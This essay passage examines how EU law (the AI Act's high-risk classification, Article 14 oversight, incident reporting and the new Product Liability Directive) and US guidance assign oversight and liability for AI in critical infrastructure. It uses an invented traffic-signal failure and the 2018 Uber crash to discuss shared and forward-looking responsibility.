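An AI system in infrastructure is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amended the Act, clarified the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not count, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does.

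Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) had proposed a narrow reading, in which a system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and is used by an organisation that a member state has formally named as critical. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. However, a backup may not be independent, as the paired seals on *Challenger* showed.

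The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists examples from the draft.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals | No | Only provides information |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | Protects the building and people in it |
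| Predicts the load on a digital network | No | Improves the service |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances in the grid | No | No direct link to harm |

The last example is the hardest to defend. The Commission concedes that a faulty forecast could mislead market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect, but most of the links in the Spanish cascade were indirect too. It is also hard to tell in practice which systems are high-risk. Another example on the list, a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, is not high-risk, though it closely resembles the high-risk system in the table.

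A company that disagrees with the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act can go to court. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected a final version by the end of 2026.

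Most of the systems in the incidents so far would fall outside Article 14 even if they had run in Europe under the current Act. TCAS, the relays in Spain and Knight's order router contained no AI. An AI version of the programs that emptied Amazon's directory entry would probably count as improving a service and so fall outside the article too. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, but lawmakers are to write similar requirements into the separate laws on those products.

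The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses described above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. A private water company could therefore install an exempt model in 2029 and run it for years without having to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

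### Which incidents companies must report

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Freshfields summarises a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Including indirect effects suits hybrid systems well, but the word "irreversible" is a problem. Engineers restored the Spanish grid within a day, so a company could argue that such a blackout is reversible.

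The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it finds a probable causal link, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule would have been useful in many software failures, where the repair destroyed the evidence.

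The two-day rule may rarely apply to infrastructure, because Article 73 makes an exception for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Under the AI Act, these providers need to report only violations of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance gives critical infrastructure under NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity law, as an example. Authorities would still learn of those incidents, but through a procedure designed for network security, which may not cover how an AI system and its overseer worked together.

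### A traffic system that nobody oversees as a whole

An invented example shows what these rules cover. A city uses an AI system from company A to set the signals at 400 junctions. The system relies on live traffic counts from company B's roadside sensors. B also sells the counts to makers of navigation apps. Because app makers dislike gaps in their data, B's software repeats the last count for up to five minutes when a sensor loses its connection.

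All three parties meet their own requirements. B's counts are accurate 99.5% of the time, as promised. A's system chooses suitable signals for the counts it receives. The city has appointed a trained overseer with the authority to intervene.

One evening the sensor at a motorway exit loses its connection while the exit is empty. The system continues to register the exit as empty and gives it the shortest green phase, which lets five cars through a minute. Then 15 cars a minute begin to arrive, so the queue grows by ten a minute. The exit has room for 30 cars. After three minutes the queue reaches the motorway, and a driver crashes into the last car. Navigation apps lengthen the queue by sending more drivers to the exit because it appears to be empty.

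The overseer's screen uses the same counts, so it also shows an empty exit. Even with correct data, she would probably have missed the queue. If she looks at each junction for five seconds, a full round takes 33 minutes, and she has about one chance in eleven of looking at this exit during those three minutes. The provider has given her the power to stop the system and switch the junction to a fixed timetable, which is a reasonable safe state, but she has no reason to do so when her screen shows no queue.

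Under the Commission's draft, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but only if the member state has named the city's road authority as critical. Otherwise, none of the duties described above apply. For a high-risk system, Article 15 requires as much resilience as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with other systems, so a regulator could say that A should have checked how old each count was. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires A and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that A needs to comply, and a breach can now lead to a fine. A should have learned about the repeated counts through such an agreement.

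Several responsibilities remain unassigned. If B later extends the five minutes to ten, the Act does not clearly oblige anyone to test the combination again, though the written agreement might. Another authority runs the motorway, and the city's overseer has no duty to watch it. The app makers have no duties here. A has to report the crash once it knows of it and suspects a link to its system, but its records show that the system worked correctly. B knows about the lost connection but does not have to report it, because B does not provide a high-risk system.

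Detailed rules for each component thus do not ensure that the components work properly together. Someone has to take responsibility for the combination, and the city is the obvious candidate because it chose both suppliers. It would need the right to test B's updates with A's system and to refuse them, as well as a source of information that does not depend on B, such as a camera at the exit.

### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

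Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Like the old rules, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It also states that software is a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

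The injured driver in the example can therefore claim against A as the manufacturer of the signal software. She has to show that the software was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it and any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. A cannot defend itself by showing that its software responded correctly to the counts, because a traffic system that relies on a count several minutes old may still be unsafe.

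B may be liable as well. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or consented to its use. If the city bought the counts and A's software was merely able to accept them, A has not consented in this sense, and a claim against B is much harder to make. B can also defend itself by showing that the fault lay in how A designed the product around the component.

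If both companies are liable, the driver can demand the full sum from either, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. A cannot reduce what it owes by arguing that the city's overseer might have prevented the crash.

Proof would be the main obstacle, since the driver knows nothing about how the two companies' software works. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume it, provided she shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. In a system where many parts affect one another, this may be the most valuable rule in the directive, because it stops the complexity that others created from counting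 against the victim.

The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and lost data. Drivers who were only delayed by the traffic jam get nothing under it, and neither would a shop that lost a day's sales in a blackout. Most of the losses in the cases so far were of this kind. The directive does not cover the city either, because the city used the software but did not manufacture it. Whether the city was negligent is a matter for national law.

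### Many hands and the nearest person

Compensating victims does not settle who deserves blame. When many officials contribute to a decision, it may be hard to find anyone who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in 1980 as the problem of many hands. Even a complete record of the decision may show that nobody did enough to deserve blame for the whole harm.

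Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, set out the usual conditions for responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome if she caused it, knew what it would involve, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. In the traffic example, B's programmer helped to cause the crash but did not know that anyone used the counts to set signals. The overseer could have changed the signals but did not know that there was a queue. The conditions for blaming a group do not fit either. The members must see themselves as a group, intend the outcome together and all contribute to it, but A, B and the city hardly know one another, and none of them intended a crash.

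Individuals can still be blamed for outcomes in complex systems, as the convictions of three Skyguide managers show. People who design the work of others sometimes know about a danger and have years to remove it. When they do, they meet all three conditions more fully than the person at the controls.

The person closest to a highly automated system often takes the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person takes the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it.

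Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, apply the idea to a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It had no category for people crossing outside a crosswalk and spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before the impact and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver, an Uber employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. She had been looking down and was allegedly watching her phone.

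Prosecutors charged only the driver, but Uber settled with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the law did not hold the company accountable at all. The driver only partly fits Elish's description, because she had some control and failed to use it. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. But Uber had given her a task that, on Bainbridge's account of vigilance, people can be expected to fail at. It is fair to conclude that both were to blame, and that the company's share was easier to foresee.

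Article 14 could produce more such cases. It requires somebody to oversee the system, and after an accident that person's name will be the easiest to find. In the traffic example, a lawyer for company A would point out that the overseer had a button and did not press it. The overseer's best protection is a record, made before the accident, of what she could see and how much time she had.

### Can responsibility be shared without disappearing?

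Lyreskog and colleagues propose that responsibility in complex systems should be mainly forward-looking, meaning a duty to bring something about, rather than backward-looking, meaning praise or blame for what has happened. They understand forward-looking responsibility as a relation in which one person owes it to another to see to something. They take this approach from healthcare ethics, where doctors, patients and relatives often make decisions together.

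The brief proposal does not explain how to divide the duties, but the traffic example suggests one way to do it. B would owe A a warning before changing how its software handles missing counts. A would owe the overseer a visible mark on any out-of-date count. The city would owe road users someone to watch the junctions where a mistake would do the most harm. None of these duties requires anyone to have foreseen this particular crash.

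One objection to shared responsibility is that what belongs to everyone may end up belonging to no one, as in the FAA administrator's "all of our fault". Some theories are open to this objection. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) studies a wristband that measures stress in a child with compulsive handwashing and alerts him before the urge takes over. His therapists depend on the sensor data, but they barely understand how it is processed and cannot control the processing. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors" and arises from relations among them. Taken literally, this would leave the parents with nobody to complain to if the wristband made the boy worse.

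Kropp and Renner do separate responsibility from accountability, which still attaches to a particular person or organisation. They add that both fragment when the members of a network are poorly coordinated and know too little about each other. If nobody is answerable because nobody knows what the others are doing, the objection is a reason to give someone the task of finding out.

Forward-looking duties also make blame easier to assign, if each duty has a named holder. If B owed A a warning and did not give it, B has broken a duty, and nobody has to prove that B could have foreseen a crash at a motorway exit. The objection is fair when shared responsibility is left vague, but it largely doesn't apply when the duties are listed by who owes what to whom.

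Such a list will never be complete, because some failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw. In such cases there may be no broken duty and no one to blame, and it is better to admit this than to pick a culprit. Strict liability can still compensate the victims, as the new directive does for injuries. The companies can also have a duty to investigate and fix what went wrong. Punishing the nearest person would not make the next failure less likely, though people may find it unsatisfying that nobody is punished.

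### Different roles for the human, different responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should distinguish between ways of putting a human "in the loop", because they give her very different amounts of influence. They borrow a tool from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. A machine may consult an outside source, called an oracle, and use its answers without examining how it reached them. In their model the human is the oracle. Let *x* be the input, *m* a computation by the machine and *f* the human's answer. The three basic arrangements are then:

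| Arrangement | Result | A route planner as an example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | *m*(*x*), or nothing if she stops it | Offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | *f*(*m*(*x*)) | Offers several routes, from which she chooses |
| Involved interaction | For instance *f*(*m*₂(*x*, *f*(*m*₁(*x*)))) | Asks about her wishes at several stages and plans accordingly |

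In trivial monitoring, *f* does not appear in the result, so her judgement can prevent an outcome but not shape it. Involved interaction gives her the most influence and can also make a large choice manageable. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ routes, more than a million, which is too many for anyone to choose from in a list.

The researchers conclude that trivial monitoring cannot be the "effective" oversight that Article 14 requires, and that regulators should encourage involved interaction. The list in Article 14 partly supports them because it includes reversing a system's output, which an overseer who can only stop the system cannot do. A formal right to decide does not guarantee effective oversight either. The researchers cite a European case about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court treated a score as an automated decision even though the process formally included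 a person after the score.

Their conclusion is too strong as a general rule, though. The FAA's halt of November 2026 only stopped new departures, and it worked because no one had to diagnose the problem first. Answering questions also takes time. If the traffic system sent its overseer a question about every count that had not changed for a minute, 400 junctions could soon produce a queue like the one at Waymo. Involved interaction suits planning a route or approving a loan better than a process that changes within seconds.

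Their more original point is that human involvement makes responsibility harder to assign. From a record of twenty questions and answers, investigators can see clearly how a result came about, but they may be unable to tell which answer mattered most. If the human only approved the final result, her part is clear, but how the machine reached it stays hidden. They call this trade-off unavoidable. It is common, but investigators could sometimes rerun the computation with one answer changed to see whether the result differs.

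This suggests that the law should match responsibility to influence. A person who could only stop the system should not answer for errors she could not see, but someone who had clear options and enough time to choose among them can answer for the choice. For involved interaction, Chiodo and colleagues look to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

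The comparison supports making each responsible employer liable for the full amount at least as well as it supports proportional shares. Under proportional shares, a victim loses part of the compensation if one employer no longer exists. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma within months and imposed full liability on each responsible employer, as the new European directive does for manufacturers. This is clearly better for injured people. Proportional shares are more useful afterwards, when the companies divide the bill, and the same reasoning gives little ground for charging any of it to an employee who did her job with reasonable care.

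### The American approach

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 14 for AI in infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that utilities and other operating companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which will leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

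The paper points out that the grid increasingly depends on AI, which itself depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. During a restart of the grid, a control room that relied on AI in a data centre without power would lose that help when it needed it most, much as Spain's grid companies lost phone contact with some power plants.

Pendleton and colleagues want resilience measures now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They draw on established practice for introducing new technology into critical systems, and address their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations. Their argument about timing is convincing because coupling is easiest to loosen while engineers are still designing the system. But their recommendations are not binding, and they acknowledge that few guardrails have emerged.

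Federal guidance on AI in infrastructure has mostly been voluntary too. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that recommends separate tasks for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, public bodies and civil society. It resembles the forward-looking division of duties that Lyreskog and colleagues describe, but it carries no penalty for those who ignore it. In December 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries issued principles for AI in industrial control systems, advising companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to build in failsafes.

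In the United States, binding duties come mainly from sector regulators and from the states, as with robotaxis. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow mandatory reliability standards, and brokers must have the controls that Knight lacked. These requirements apply whether or not a program contains AI, which is an advantage over the AI Act because a program that follows fixed rules can start a cascade as easily as one that has learned its rules. Europe also has sector rules of this kind, and the AI Act adds to them. The American arrangement is weaker where a sector has no strong regulator, as in cloud computing, or where the harm arises between two sectors.

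If an American city installed the traffic system from the example, federal law would not require it to appoint an overseer. The injured driver would have to sue under her state's law, which may not have settled whether software is a product.
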